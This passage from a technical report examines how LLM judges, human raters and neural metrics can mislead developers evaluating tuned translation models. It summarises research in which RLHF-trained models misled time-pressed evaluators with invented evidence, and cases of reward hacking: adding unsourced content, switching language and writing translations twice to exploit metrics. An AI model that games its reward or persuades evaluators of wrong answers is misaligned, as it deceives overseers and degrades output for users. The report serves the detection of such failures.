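where p is the probability of choosing a given story, and surprise is the average negative log-probability per token under a base model. A negative b means that the judge prefers predictable stories, and a positive c means that it prefers longer ones.

| | OLMo-2, base | OLMo-2, final | Zephyr, base | Zephyr, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
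| b, asked which is "better" | −0.057 | −0.069 | +0.024 | +0.076 |
| c, asked which is "better" | −0.069 | −0.158 | +0.071 | +0.175 |
| c, asked which is "more creative" | +0.005 | +0.108 | +0.121 | +0.202 |
| Average disagreement between orders, "more creative" | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

By the best estimates, no tuned judge's preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point. The data are also consistent with growth of up to 2.7 points on an average pair and about 5 points on the pairs that differed most.

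Length had a larger effect. If the logarithms are natural, doubling a story's length gained it about 5 points with Zephyr's base judge and 12 after DPO. When OLMo-2's judges were asked which story was better, they penalised length instead, and the penalty for doubling it grew from about 5 points to 11 after tuning. When asked which story was more creative, tuned judges in both families favoured longer stories more than their base models did, and their verdicts depended more on the order of the stories.

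These results count against the idea that judges prefer tuned text because tuning taught them to like predictable writing. They do not rule out that judges liked predictable writing before tuning, and OLMo-2's base judge already slightly preferred predictable stories. They also do not test for self-preference, because no judge read stories written by its own model family.

The study is also limited to two families of small models and ten story prompts, with no translation, so the strongest current judges may behave differently. Each pair compared stories from two training stages, which made it hard to separate a preference for predictable text from a preference for later-stage writing. The researchers tried to avoid this by building pairs from a single model, but three of the eight less predictable stories they checked had serious lapses in logic. Reading blind, the two researchers preferred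 the more predictable story in six of the eight pairs, so a preference for predictable text can be partly justified.

### Inserted errors

A developer can test whether a judge notices mistakes by damaging a good output and checking whether the judge prefers the intact version. Swapping the order of the outputs and matching their lengths do not test this. Nik Khah and Bahreini paired stories with copies whose words they had scrambled. Every judge chose the intact story at least 88% of the time when asked which was better, but the tuned judges chose it only 13 to 48% of the time when asked which was more creative, so a small change in the prompt's wording can make a judge unreliable.

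But scrambled text is an easy test. When the alternative was an intact story written for a different prompt, the judges chose the right story only 50 to 70% of the time, even when asked which was better. The equivalent in translation is a fluent sentence that does not match its source. A developer should therefore insert errors that leave the text fluent, such as a missing negation, a changed number or an omitted clause. Inserting the same errors into outputs from before and after tuning also shows whether the tuned style makes the errors harder to notice.

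A judge that passes a known-answer test can still have other biases. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (Qian, 2026), a judge answered all 16 known-answer trials correctly but chose the shorter text in 68% of the pairs where its verdict did not depend on the order of the texts. The trained model then acquired this preference through DPO.

### Crowd workers and professional translators

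Human judges need checking too. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers and professional translators rate the same English-to-German translations on a scale from 0 to 6. A separate group of professionals marked errors under MQM, which is reported here as a penalty, so lower scores are better.

| | Crowd workers | Professionals | MQM penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
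| Human translation B | 5.31 | 5.16 | 0.75 |
| Human translation A | 5.20 | 4.90 | 0.91 |
| Human paraphrase of a reference | 5.04 | 4.32 | 1.41 |
| Best system | 5.11 | 3.95 | 2.02 |

Crowd workers scored human translation A and the best system 0.09 points apart, while professionals scored them 0.95 points apart. Crowd workers also rated the system above the paraphrase, while professionals rated it below. The researchers suggest that crowd workers favour literal translations because these are easier to check. Such raters may underrate a tuned model that translates more freely, so a weak crowd preference for the model does not show that tuning failed.

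Expertise also affects consistency. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) compared professional translators with language-technology researchers who were native speakers of the source language. The professionals saw a wider gap between human and machine translation and agreed with one another more often, though their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.25, compared with 0.13 for the researchers.

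### What the rater can see

A rater who sees only the translation can judge its fluency but can't easily judge its accuracy. Läubli and colleagues quote a machine translation of a Chinese article in which a Hong Kong festival is the "Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and the "Python Cultural Festival" in the next. The translation also dates the event to July, although the source sentence gives no month. "Python Cultural Festival" reads well enough in isolation, so a rater would need the source or the previous sentence to notice the mistake.

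The team had professionals compare a human translation with a machine translation. Some saw the source and chose the more accurate translation, while others saw only the English and chose the more fluent one. The table gives their choices, with some shares calculated from the published counts.

| | Preferred the system | Tie | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source shown, single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
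| Source shown, whole documents | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| Source hidden, single sentences | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% |
| Source hidden, whole documents | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

For single sentences, the two groups leaned in opposite directions, although the preference for the system was not statistically significant. This system's weakness was its English. A preference-tuned model may have the opposite weakness, as in the Amazon experiment, where translators found much better fluency but worse accuracy. If only the raters without the source prefer the tuned model, its fluency is probably hiding errors of meaning.

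Raters who see a reference instead of the source may, like the crowd workers in Shu and colleagues' experiment, penalise a correct translation for departing from the reference, or they may accept one that repeats the reference's mistake. In the 2020 WMT campaign, crowd workers using this method for Chinese to English ranked a second human translation last of nine outputs. The professionals in the 2021 study ranked the same translation second of ten. The two groups differed in expertise as well as in what they saw, so the reference may not explain the whole reversal.

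Ratings made against a reference translation are not independent of BLEU, because both can penalise a tuned model for the same valid change of wording. If raters who see the reference rate the tuned model lower than bilingual raters who see the source do, the developer should check the reference before concluding that the translation got worse.

### Wrong answers that persuade

Tuning on human approval can also teach a model to make errors harder to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on questions about long texts and on programming problems. Evaluators had three minutes to check an answer against a passage of about 5,000 tokens, or ten minutes to check a program. For the questions, one reward model was trained specifically for that task and another on general preferences between chatbot answers.

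| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval, percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more of the models' answers after RLHF, but correctness hardly changed. The models supported wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence and wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' simple tests.

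Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the code and questioned whether this was ordinary RLHF. In ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the stories were cut so short during training that about 86 to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model was not given the stories, so the model had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing. With full stories, a newer model and other fixes, accuracy under the general reward rose from 49% to 72%.

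In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately withheld the text from the reward model to imitate people without time to check a long document. They also consider truncation common in practice. The critics did not repeat the human study or rerun the task-specific and programming experiments. The critics accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that the experiment shows how strong that incentive is in normal training.

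The human results still show that approval under time pressure can rise without any gain in correctness, but not how often standard RLHF has this effect. A developer can test for it by having experts judge a sample of outputs from both checkpoints, with access to the source and ample time. If the experts favor the tuned model by a much smaller margin than hurried raters do, persuasive errors are a likely cause.

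### When style is part of quality

Correcting for every feature that influences a judge could remove real improvements. A translation can be accurate and still read awkwardly, which is why MQM includes categories for style and fluency. In the 2021 study, awkward style accounted for 14.6% of the errors marked in English to German, and systems lost about twice as many points for it as human translators did. But the systems lost over four times as many points for mistranslation as for awkward style, so better style does not make up for many errors of meaning.

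Display order and the author's identity have no bearing on the quality of a given text, so a developer can always remove their effects. Length and formatting, however, can affect quality. A list may make instructions easier to follow, and a longer summary may include a fact that the shorter one missed. The regression on length treats the whole effect of length as bias, so if tuning improved the summaries by adding missing facts, the regression removes that improvement too.

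In a hypothetical example, a judge compares 1,000 pairs of summaries, each with one from before tuning and one from after. The summary from after tuning comes first in half the pairs, and there are no ties.

| Length of the tuned model's summary | Pairs | Wins for the tuned model | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% longer | 600 | 420 | 70% |
| Within 10% | 300 | 162 | 54% |
| More than 10% shorter | 100 | 38 | 38% |
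| All pairs | 1,000 | 620 | 62% |

Keeping only the pairs whose summaries are similar in length lowers the tuned model's win rate from 62% to 54%. With 300 pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 60%, so the tuned model may have no advantage.

Now suppose people read the 600 pairs in which the tuned summary was longer. In 100 of them the extra text adds an important fact, and the tuned model wins 90. In the other 500 the extra text is only padding, and the tuned model wins 330. In the 100 pairs where the tuned summary was shorter, it left out only padding. If padding didn't influence the judge, the tuned model would presumably win 54% of those 500 pairs and of the 100 shorter ones, as it does at equal length. That gives 90 + 270 + 162 + 54 = 576 wins, or about 58%. Bias towards padding therefore accounts for about 4 points of the original 62%. Matching on length removes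 almost 4 more points, which came from including important facts.

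## Checking for reward hacking

Reward hacking and real improvement can look the same in the scores, but they differ in how much of the rise in reward reflects better translations. A simple model gives that share and shows why a second metric not used in training can also overstate it.

### How much of a gain is real

Write a metric's score for a translation as M = Q + e, where Q is true quality and e is the metric's error. Suppose Q and e vary independently among the possible translations of a sentence, both follow normal distributions, and we measure everything from the average. Translations that score m then have an average quality of

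m · Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(e))

If true quality and scoring error have equal variance, a translation that scores one point above the mean is, on average, only half a point better than the mean. The other half point is favourable error.

The same fraction applies to training. By the covariance identity derived earlier, increasing the weight on the reward M raises mean quality Q at the rate Cov(Q, M) and mean reward at the rate Var(M). The fraction above is the first rate divided by the second.

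Now let a second metric, M′ = Q + e′, score the selected translations. If its errors have the same variance as those of M and correlate with them at ρ, then for each point gained on M it shows a gain of

(Var(Q) + ρ Var(e)) / (Var(Q) + Var(e))

Suppose the reward and a held-out metric each equal true quality plus an error that is independent of quality. If quality and both errors are normally distributed with equal variances, and the errors have correlation ρ = 0.6, then selecting outputs whose reward is one point higher raises the held-out metric by 0.8 points on average, although true quality rises by only 0.5. The held-out metric therefore measures the real gain accurately only if its errors are uncorrelated with those of the reward.

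| Error variance divided by quality variance | Real gain per point of reward | Gain on a second metric, ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.68 |

The last row may describe strong models best. As a model improves, its candidate translations differ less in quality, but the metric's errors don't necessarily shrink. If the spread of quality halves, the model moves from the middle row to the last, where two thirds of the gain still appears on the second metric but only a fifth of the gain is real.

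In this model, selection never makes translations worse, but it can if the metric tends to overrate bad translations, which makes Q and e negatively correlated, or if e is very large for a few outputs, like the translation with an omission in the four-candidate example. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the metric and always earns the top score, and its quality is 5 standard deviations below average. The other candidates follow the model with equal variances.

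| Candidates to choose from | Chance that a flawed one wins | Average quality of the winner, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| 20 | 2% | +1.2 |
| 50 | 5% | +1.3 |
| 128 | 12% | +1.0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −2.3 |

The winner's score rises throughout the table, but its quality peaks at around 50 candidates. Reinforcement learning samples far more outputs than most tests do, so it can find flaws in the reward that a developer missed when checking it.

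### Neural metrics on selected translations

MBR decoding tests these predictions cleanly because it changes which translation the system outputs but not the model. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) had Gemini 1.0 Pro generate 128 translations of each source text. They picked one with each of many metrics, using MBR decoding for metrics that need a reference and choosing the highest-scoring translation for QE metrics. The baseline was greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next word. The table gives averages over 14 language pairs.

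| Translation chosen by | MetricX (lower is better) | XCOMET-XXL | CometKiwi-XXL | COMET-22 | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.58 | 82.3 | 76.8 | 85.2 | 57.2 |
| MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 79.0 | 84.9 | 50.3 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 80.8 | 85.0 | 50.4 |
| CometKiwi-XXL | 1.43 | 86.6 | 85.5 | 85.2 | 51.7 |
| COMET-22 | 1.40 | 84.7 | 79.3 | 87.4 | 55.3 |

On each metric, the translations selected with that metric scored highest, but they also scored higher than greedy decoding on most of the other neural metrics. A developer who selected translations with MetricX and evaluated them with XCOMET-XXL would have seen a gain of 3.2 points.

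Human raters marked errors under MQM in 400 segments for each of six language pairs. In their ratings, selection with a single metric did not generally beat greedy decoding, and in some cases it was significantly worse, as with MetricX for Chinese to English. On Chinese user reviews, selection with MetricX cut the average penalty for fluency errors from 0.51 to 0.22 but raised the penalty for accuracy errors from 1.23 to 2.36.

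One of the Chinese sources means "Seller says not yet, can ship in the afternoon." MetricX and XCOMET-XXL both selected a translation in which the sellers "don't have it in stock yet", which the rater marked as a serious accuracy error. XCOMET-XXL gave this translation a perfect 1.000, but CometKiwi-XXL scored it 0.70, compared with 0.83 for the greedy translation.

Kovacs and colleagues suggest that MBR decoding can favour such errors because it compares the candidates with one another, so a fluent mistake that many candidates share counts as agreement. They also suggest that people preferred MBR output in earlier studies because those studies used weaker models, whose fluency could still improve. That fits the last row of the variance table, but the study used one translation model and a single rater per segment, so it cannot establish the cause.

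An ensemble of metrics worked better. For each source, the team ranked the 128 candidates on every metric in a set and kept the candidate with the best average rank. One ensemble, which combined neural and string metrics, significantly beat greedy decoding and had the best human scores in five of the six language pairs.

Under the error model, averaging k metrics whose errors have equal variance and correlate at ρ multiplies the error variance by (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k. With equal variances and ρ = 0.6, five metrics raise the real share of the gain from 50% to 60%, and adding more such metrics cannot raise it above 62.5%. Five metrics with uncorrelated errors would raise it to 83%. Adding a different kind of metric therefore helps more than adding another of the same kind.

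Comparing candidates directly may also help. Wu and colleagues report that their round-robin vote among language models correlated much better with human judgments than standard selection with quality metrics.

### Data filtering, LLM judges and a proposed correction

A metric can also influence a system less directly. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) calls it metric interference when developers evaluate a system with a metric they also used to build it, knowingly or not, or with a related metric. The paper compares MBR decoding with a milder case, in which a metric only selects training data.

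For the milder case, they trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 80,000 translation pairs from a pool of 10 million, chosen either at random or by highest score on CometKiwi, xCOMET or MetricX. On English to Chinese, the model trained on each metric's top-scoring pairs did best on that same metric. But filtering with CometKiwi improved all nine measures in the study, including BLEU, which rose from 21.7 to 26.2. The improvement over random data is therefore credible, but we can't tell from these scores which filter is best.

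MBR decoding produced a sharper conflict between metrics. Using COMET to select among 20 candidates from the translation model Tower-v2-7B raised the COMET score from 87.2 to 88.4 but lowered chrF from 43.2 to 39.8. Selecting with LLM judges had a similar effect. When Prometheus 2 was used to select Chinese-to-English translations, its own score rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.6 to 80.8 and chrF from 49.8 to 47.0.

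Pombal and colleagues then looked at individual segments. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter one, without any selection, moved COMET and chrF in the same direction in over 70% of segments. When they selected with COMET, the share was about 63%, and in roughly a third of segments COMET rose while chrF fell. Even where chrF did not change, COMET rose by almost 2 points on average.

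Harmless paraphrase could cause part of this shift, so the human scores are better evidence. On English-to-Chinese data from WMT24, the same rise in COMET came with a smaller rise in human scores for Tower-v2, which used COMET for selection, than for GPT-4. But these are different models, so selection may not explain the whole difference.

MintAdjust, a proposed correction, learns to predict a segment's COMET score from its scores on other metrics, using translations that no metric selected. It then replaces the affected system's COMET scores with these predictions. If selection has inflated COMET scores more than scores on the other metrics, the prediction will be lower than the raw score.

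The table shows how well each measure ranked Tower-v2 against other WMT24 systems across 11 language pairs. Soft pairwise accuracy is higher when a metric and human raters are about equally certain which of two systems is better.

| Soft pairwise accuracy | Against all systems | Against the strongest systems |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| MetricX-XL | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.828 | 0.678 |
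| COMET with MintAdjust | 0.828 | 0.685 |

The correction made almost no difference. Switching to MetricX-XL did not help either, and chrF did much worse even though its errors have little in common with COMET's. A metric used as a check needs to track quality and also have errors unrelated to those of the metric it checks.

Versions of MintAdjust that used only reference-based metrics reached 0.851 to 0.866 against all systems, but the team compared these versions on the same test data, so the best result may be partly luck. The method also requires knowing which metric shaped the system, and the metrics it relies on may themselves be inflated. The tests covered one affected system and one interfering metric, and did not include preference tuning.

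### What models learn to exploit

During training, a model can move towards outputs it hardly ever produced before. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) observed this in *RIVAL* while training a model to translate colloquial video subtitles. They trained a reward model to tell GPT-4o's translations from those of the model they wanted to improve, and it was right 99.5% of the time. They then used it as the reward for reinforcement learning.

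The reward rose throughout training. GPT-4o also scored the outputs, and the gap between its scores for the strong translations and for the model's own translations narrowed and then widened. By the end, the model was adding content that was not in the source and receiving high rewards for it. Output length was not obviously abnormal, so a simple length check would have missed the problem.

Li and colleagues attribute the failure to a shift in the outputs. The reward model had learned to detect the original model's translation errors but had not been trained on the new ones. To fix this, they periodically retrain the reward model on current outputs and have it predict BLEU as well. GPT-4o is not a fully independent judge, since its own translations served as the good examples. But that should have favoured a model trained to resemble GPT-4o, so the later decline in its ratings is still informative.

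Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, found cruder failures in multilingual translation. They trained LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, a model for about 100 languages, on source texts alone, with MetricX as a QE reward. They then added two repairs. A language check gives the lowest reward to any output in the wrong language. A word-alignment score matches source and output words by meaning and penalises unmatched words, which suggest an omission if they are in the source or an addition if they are in the output.

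| | Before training | MetricX only | With language check | With language check and word alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs in the wrong language | 7.7% | 92.4% | 4.0% | 4.4% |
| Average length in tokens (references: 62) | 83 | 40 | 79 | 65 |
| spBLEU | 15.7 | 1.5 | 12.4 | 18.1 |
| xCOMET, lowest score for wrong language | 65.7 | 0.0 | 70.8 | 70.3 |

spBLEU is a version of BLEU that counts pieces of words. The last two rows cover translation from seven languages into many others. With MetricX as the only reward, the model almost stopped writing in the requested language. The language check fixed this, but the outputs were still 27% longer than the references. Word alignment brought their length close to the references' and raised spBLEU by almost 6 points, while xCOMET fell slightly.

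A neural metric can mislead a developer choosing settings, such as the weight given to word alignment. On validation data, raising this weight from 0 to 20 increased spBLEU from 12.9 to 19.7, but xCOMET fell from 73.6 to 72.5 and MetricX also got worse. Liu and colleagues trusted spBLEU and chose 20. Despite its limits, the string metric detected added text better in this case.

For Azerbaijani to Portuguese, raters preferred the final model in 42% of cases and the untrained one in 24%. For English to Kannada, the figures were 51% and 10%. These results support the method as a whole, but the raters did not compare versions with and without word alignment.

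In an experiment with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the model learned to write its translation twice in every output, which the larger models did not do. MetricX receives the source, the translation and any reference joined together, so it treated the second copy as a reference that matched the first.

The flaws a model can exploit differ between metrics, so a developer has to test the one used as the reward. Liu and colleagues report that a quality estimation (QE) model can give a perfect score to an output that only repeats the source. When Kocmi and colleagues tested CometKiwi-XL, however, untranslated sources scored 0.23 on average and references 0.55. A text made of the first half of the source and the second half of the reference scored 0.38, about the same as half a reference on its own.

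Some cases are harder to judge. In *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026) rewarded a translation model with the average of CometKiwi and LaBSE, which measures how similar in meaning two sentences in different languages are. Scores on chrF++, a variant of chrF that also counts words, rose for all 13 target languages. For Yoruba, however, the larger model gained only 0.12 points on chrF++ and lost 0.006 on COMET-22, which the researchers interpret as a sign of reward hacking.

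Both changes are small, and COMET-22 may be unreliable for Yoruba, but the direction still matters. COMET-22 and CometKiwi were trained on the same ratings, so using CometKiwi as the reward should also inflate COMET-22 scores. A fall in COMET-22 is therefore stronger evidence of a problem than a rise would be of improvement.

### Tower-v2 and Shy-hunyuan-MT in the WMT campaigns

The WMT campaigns show the same effects in competing systems. In 2024, Tower-v2 used MBR decoding with COMET. The organisers' automatic ranking combined MetricX-XL and CometKiwi-XL, so it did not include the metric used to choose the translations. Pombal and colleagues report that Tower-v2 came first in every language pair in the automatic ranking but not in the human one. Human raters put GPT-4 first for English to Chinese. This matches the case in the error model where a second metric overstates a gain because it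 shares errors with the metric used for selection.

In 2025, the clearest case was Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers used XCOMET-XXL and an LLM judge built on DeepSeek-V3 as rewards. The organisers' ranking for most language pairs combined XCOMET-XL, MetricX, CometKiwi and two LLM judges, so it included measures closely related to both rewards. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), published that August before the human results, placed Shy-hunyuan-MT at the top of almost every table. The model led in 15 of the 16 language pairs that people later rated. According to the human ratings, it could have placed first in only two of them, English to Italian and English to Korean.

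| Shy-hunyuan-MT in 2025 | Human rank range | Mean human score | Best system's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Italian | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| English to Chinese | 2–4 | 88.2 | 88.4 |
| English to Russian | 2 | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| English to Estonian | 5–6 | 70.3 | 78.8 |
| English to Japanese | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 11–16 | 3.2 | 77.0 |

The ranks count the human translation as an entry, and the automatic ranking put Shy-hunyuan-MT first in all six rows.

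Dialect probably explains Shy-hunyuan-MT's score of 3.2 for Egyptian Arabic. Kocmi and colleagues note that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead, though they do not name this one. Eight other systems also scored below 4. The three annotators' scores had a correlation of 0.96, which is consistent with one obvious feature deciding most scores.

The automatic ranking still failed badly, because it placed six of these nine systems above GPT-4.1, which people scored at 77.0. But Shy-hunyuan-MT may have written Modern Standard Arabic before reinforcement learning, so the result does not show that the reward caused it to use the wrong variety. Only a comparison with the earlier checkpoint could settle that. The English-to-Japanese results are better evidence of inflated scores, because no similar failure is known there.

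Shy-hunyuan-MT was nevertheless a good system. In 10 language pairs, it was the best entry in the constrained track, which required open models of at most 20 billion parameters. In the extra annotation of 40 English-to-Serbian documents, errors made up 7.0% of its words, compared with 7.8% for the human translation and 5.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. About 3.5% of its words were in exceptionally idiomatic passages. A system can therefore be strong and still have inflated scores. The campaign did not test the model before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from these results how much of its quality came from the rewards.

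Using metrics to build a system doesn't always inflate its rank either. Algharb also selected its translations with metrics. For English to Chinese, human raters ranked it first, although its average automatic score was worse than Shy-hunyuan-MT's.

### Running the tests

A developer can look for reward hacking in four steps, starting with the cheapest.

The developer can score both checkpoints with measures unrelated to the reward. If the reward is a neural metric trained on human ratings, useful measures include word alignment, the length of the output relative to the source, and the share of names and numbers that survive translation. A string metric also helps, though it can penalize valid paraphrases. To learn how these measures normally change as the reward rises, the developer can compare a small and a large model that were both trained without any metric, as Pombal and colleagues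 did. If one point of reward usually comes with a clear gain in word alignment, but the tuned model gained three points of reward and no word alignment, the reward is probably inflated.

**Plotting scores by training step can show where reward hacking begins.** The developer scores saved checkpoints with the reward and with the unrelated measures, and has people rate a small sample from each. If the reward keeps rising after the other measures start to fall, as GPT-4o's scores did for the subtitle model, reward hacking is likely from that point on. An earlier checkpoint may be the better one to release. If the other measures only level off, the model may have no real improvements left to make. For a system that selects among candidates, the developer plots scores by the number of candidates instead. Results for 1, 10 and 100 candidates show whether choosing from a larger pool still improves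 the translations.

Rare flaws caused by reward hacking are easier to find in the outputs with the highest rewards. If 1% of outputs contain a flaw, a random sample of 50 has about a 60% chance of missing it, but most of the 50 highest-scoring outputs may contain it. The reader needs the source text to check these outputs for accuracy. Because the flaw is more common in them than in outputs overall, the developer needs a larger random sample to estimate its rate once they know what to look for.

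The inserted-error test for judges also works on the reward. The developer removes a clause from each of a few hundred translations and scores them again. If the score hardly falls, the reward does little to stop the model from leaving out content. Even if the score does fall, the drop may be too small. If a missing clause lowers the score by 0.02 and smoother phrasing raises it by 0.05, training can favour a smooth translation with a clause missing. The same test works for added clauses, copied source text, output in the wrong language and a translation written twice.

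Developers can run part of this last test before training. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues built six translations of graded quality for each of 50 sentences per language and checked whether the reward ranked them correctly. For Yoruba, the strength of the correlation between reward and quality was 0.94 with LaBSE alone and 0.81 with CometKiwi alone, which would have given a developer reason not to rely on CometKiwi for that language. But averaged over all languages, every mix of the two reached at least 0.90, and the suspicious Yoruba result still appeared after training. Graded examples contain only the mistakes that a developer thought to include, so developers need to repeat the test with any new mistakes they find in the tuned model's highest-scoring outputs.

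## Testing which measures agree with people

When two measures disagree about a tuned model, a developer has to decide which one to believe. The usual evidence comes from meta-evaluation, in which people rate a set of translations, each measure scores the same translations, and researchers compute how closely each measure's scores agree with the human ratings. The result depends on which statistic they use and which systems they include.

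### Ranking whole systems

To compare a measure with people at system level, researchers average the scores of each system's translations. For years they then computed the Pearson correlation between the measure's averages and the human ones. This correlation shows how closely the two sets of averages follow a straight line, and one unusual system can dominate it, as Mathur and colleagues demonstrated in 2020. *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (Shayegh and Kazemi, 2026) describes how researchers then turned to statistics based on pairs of systems.

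Suppose people give four good systems 80, 81, 82 and 83 points, and a metric gives the same systems 83, 82, 81 and 80. The metric ranks them in reverse order, so the correlation is −1. If we add a fifth system that gets 40 from both, the correlation rises to 0.99. A tuned model and its untuned version are usually close in quality, so a correlation that depends on one very bad system doesn't show whether the metric can rank the two correctly.

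Pairwise accuracy is the share of system pairs for which the metric and people agree on the better system. In the example, the metric is right about the four pairs that include the bad system and wrong about the other six, so it scores 40%. Including the bad system still raises the score, but it no longer hides the metric's errors on the other pairs.

Pairwise accuracy treats a tiny difference between two systems like a large one. Soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), which WMT adopted in 2024, also takes certainty into account. Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, give the formula as

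SPA = average over all system pairs of (1 − |p_human − p_metric|)

Each p is a one-sided p-value from a permutation test, which repeatedly swaps the two systems' scores on randomly chosen segments and records how often the shuffled difference favours the first system at least as much as the real difference does. A p near 0 means the first system is clearly better, a p near 1 means the second is, and 0.5 means the scores don't distinguish them.

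Here is an invented example with three systems.

| Pair | p from human ratings | p from the metric | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against C | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| B against C | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| A against B | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The differences average 0.32, so SPA is 0.68. Pairwise accuracy is almost the same, at 2 of 3, but it counts B against C as fully correct, even though people could hardly tell those systems apart and the metric separated them clearly. It counts A against B as fully wrong, even though the metric barely separated them. SPA gives partial credit for both pairs.

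A metric that could never separate two systems, with p always at 0.5, would still score 0.5 on pairs where people are certain. An SPA near 0.5 therefore means that a metric provides almost no information about which system is better.

### Scoring single translations

A metric can rank systems well and still be unreliable on single translations, because averaging cancels random errors. Suppose system A is 2 points better than system B, and the difference between their metric scores is normally distributed across segments, with a mean of 2 points and a standard deviation of 20. The metric then has only a 54% chance of scoring A higher on a single segment, but a 98% chance when the scores are averaged over 400 segments.

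If the metric also overrates system B by 3 points, the probability that it favours A falls only from 54% to 48% on one segment, but from 98% to 16% over 400 segments. Agreement on single translations can therefore look almost normal even when the metric is badly biased towards one system. A metric used as a reward may have this bias towards the model trained on it.

WMT25 measured agreement on single translations with tie-calibrated accuracy. For each pair of translations of the same source, a metric is counted as right if it gives the higher score to the translation that annotators prefer, or if both the metric and the annotators rate the pair as a tie. Annotators often give two translations the same score, but most metrics almost never do. The method therefore treats small differences in a metric's scores as ties, using whichever threshold gives that metric the highest accuracy.

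Ties can account for much of a metric's measured accuracy. DiIanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, examined the WMT24 data for English to German. A metric that gave every translation of a source the same score reached an accuracy of 0.429. Such a metric is right only when annotators rate two translations equally, so about 43% of the pairs must have been ties. BLEU and chrF both scored 0.431, and the best metric scored 0.542.

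DiIanni and Deutsch propose pairwise difference Pearson (PDP) instead. For every two translations of the same source, it takes the difference between their human scores, d_h, and the difference between their metric scores, d_m. It then correlates these differences across the whole test set. Each pair enters in both orders, so the differences average zero and the correlation simplifies to

PDP = Σ d_h · d_m / √(Σ d_h² · Σ d_m²)

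PDP gives large differences more weight. Suppose people's scores for two translations of one source differ by 24 points because one translation has a serious error, and their scores for two translations of another source differ by 1 point. One metric gives differences of 5 and −1 for these pairs, and a second gives −1 and 5. Each metric ranks one pair correctly, so they have the same accuracy, but PDP is 0.97 for the first metric, which ranks the pair with the serious error correctly, and −0.16 for the second.

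To test PDP, DiIanni and Deutsch treated two further rounds of human annotation as if they were metrics. For English to German in 2023, PDP ranked them 1st and 2nd, while tie-calibrated accuracy ranked them 5th and 8th. If people are better raters than metrics, PDP's order is more believable. They also built a perfect detector for each category of MQM error. The detectors' PDP scores followed the severity of the errors in each category (rank correlation of 0.74, versus 0.30 for tie-calibrated accuracy). Their tie-calibrated accuracy scores depended more on the number of errors in the category.

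One extreme score can distort PDP, as it can any Pearson correlation. PDP also changes little when a metric unfairly favours one system. DiIanni and Deutsch count this as a strength, because system-level statistics should pick up such a bias. But a developer with one newly tuned model can't rule out an inflated score from a high PDP alone.

### The surprise of WMT25

In 2025, old formulas beat recent learned metrics, which Lavie and colleagues had expected to do well, as in earlier years. The table gives averages over the 14 language pairs that had references. YiSi-1 works much like BERTScore but gives rare words more weight, and MetricX-25 is a newer version of MetricX built on a 12-billion-parameter language model.

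| | SPA, all systems | SPA, without metric-tuned systems | Accuracy on single translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.849 | 0.840 | 0.489 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.791 | 0.789 | 0.558 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | 0.770 | 0.764 | 0.553 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 | 0.539 |
| CometKiwi | 0.526 | 0.551 | 0.484 |

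GPT-4.1 was the best at ranking systems, even though it saw no reference, but it was mediocre on single translations. Claude 4 showed the same pattern more strongly, with an SPA of 0.833 and an accuracy of 0.352. One possible reason is that LLM judges tend to give round scores. If a judge gives two translations 85, tie-calibrated accuracy counts the tie as an error whenever annotators saw a small difference. But LLM judges can do well at both levels. TASER-Ref, which prompts OpenAI's o3 to reason about a translation and its reference, had an SPA of 0.846 and an accuracy of 0.549.

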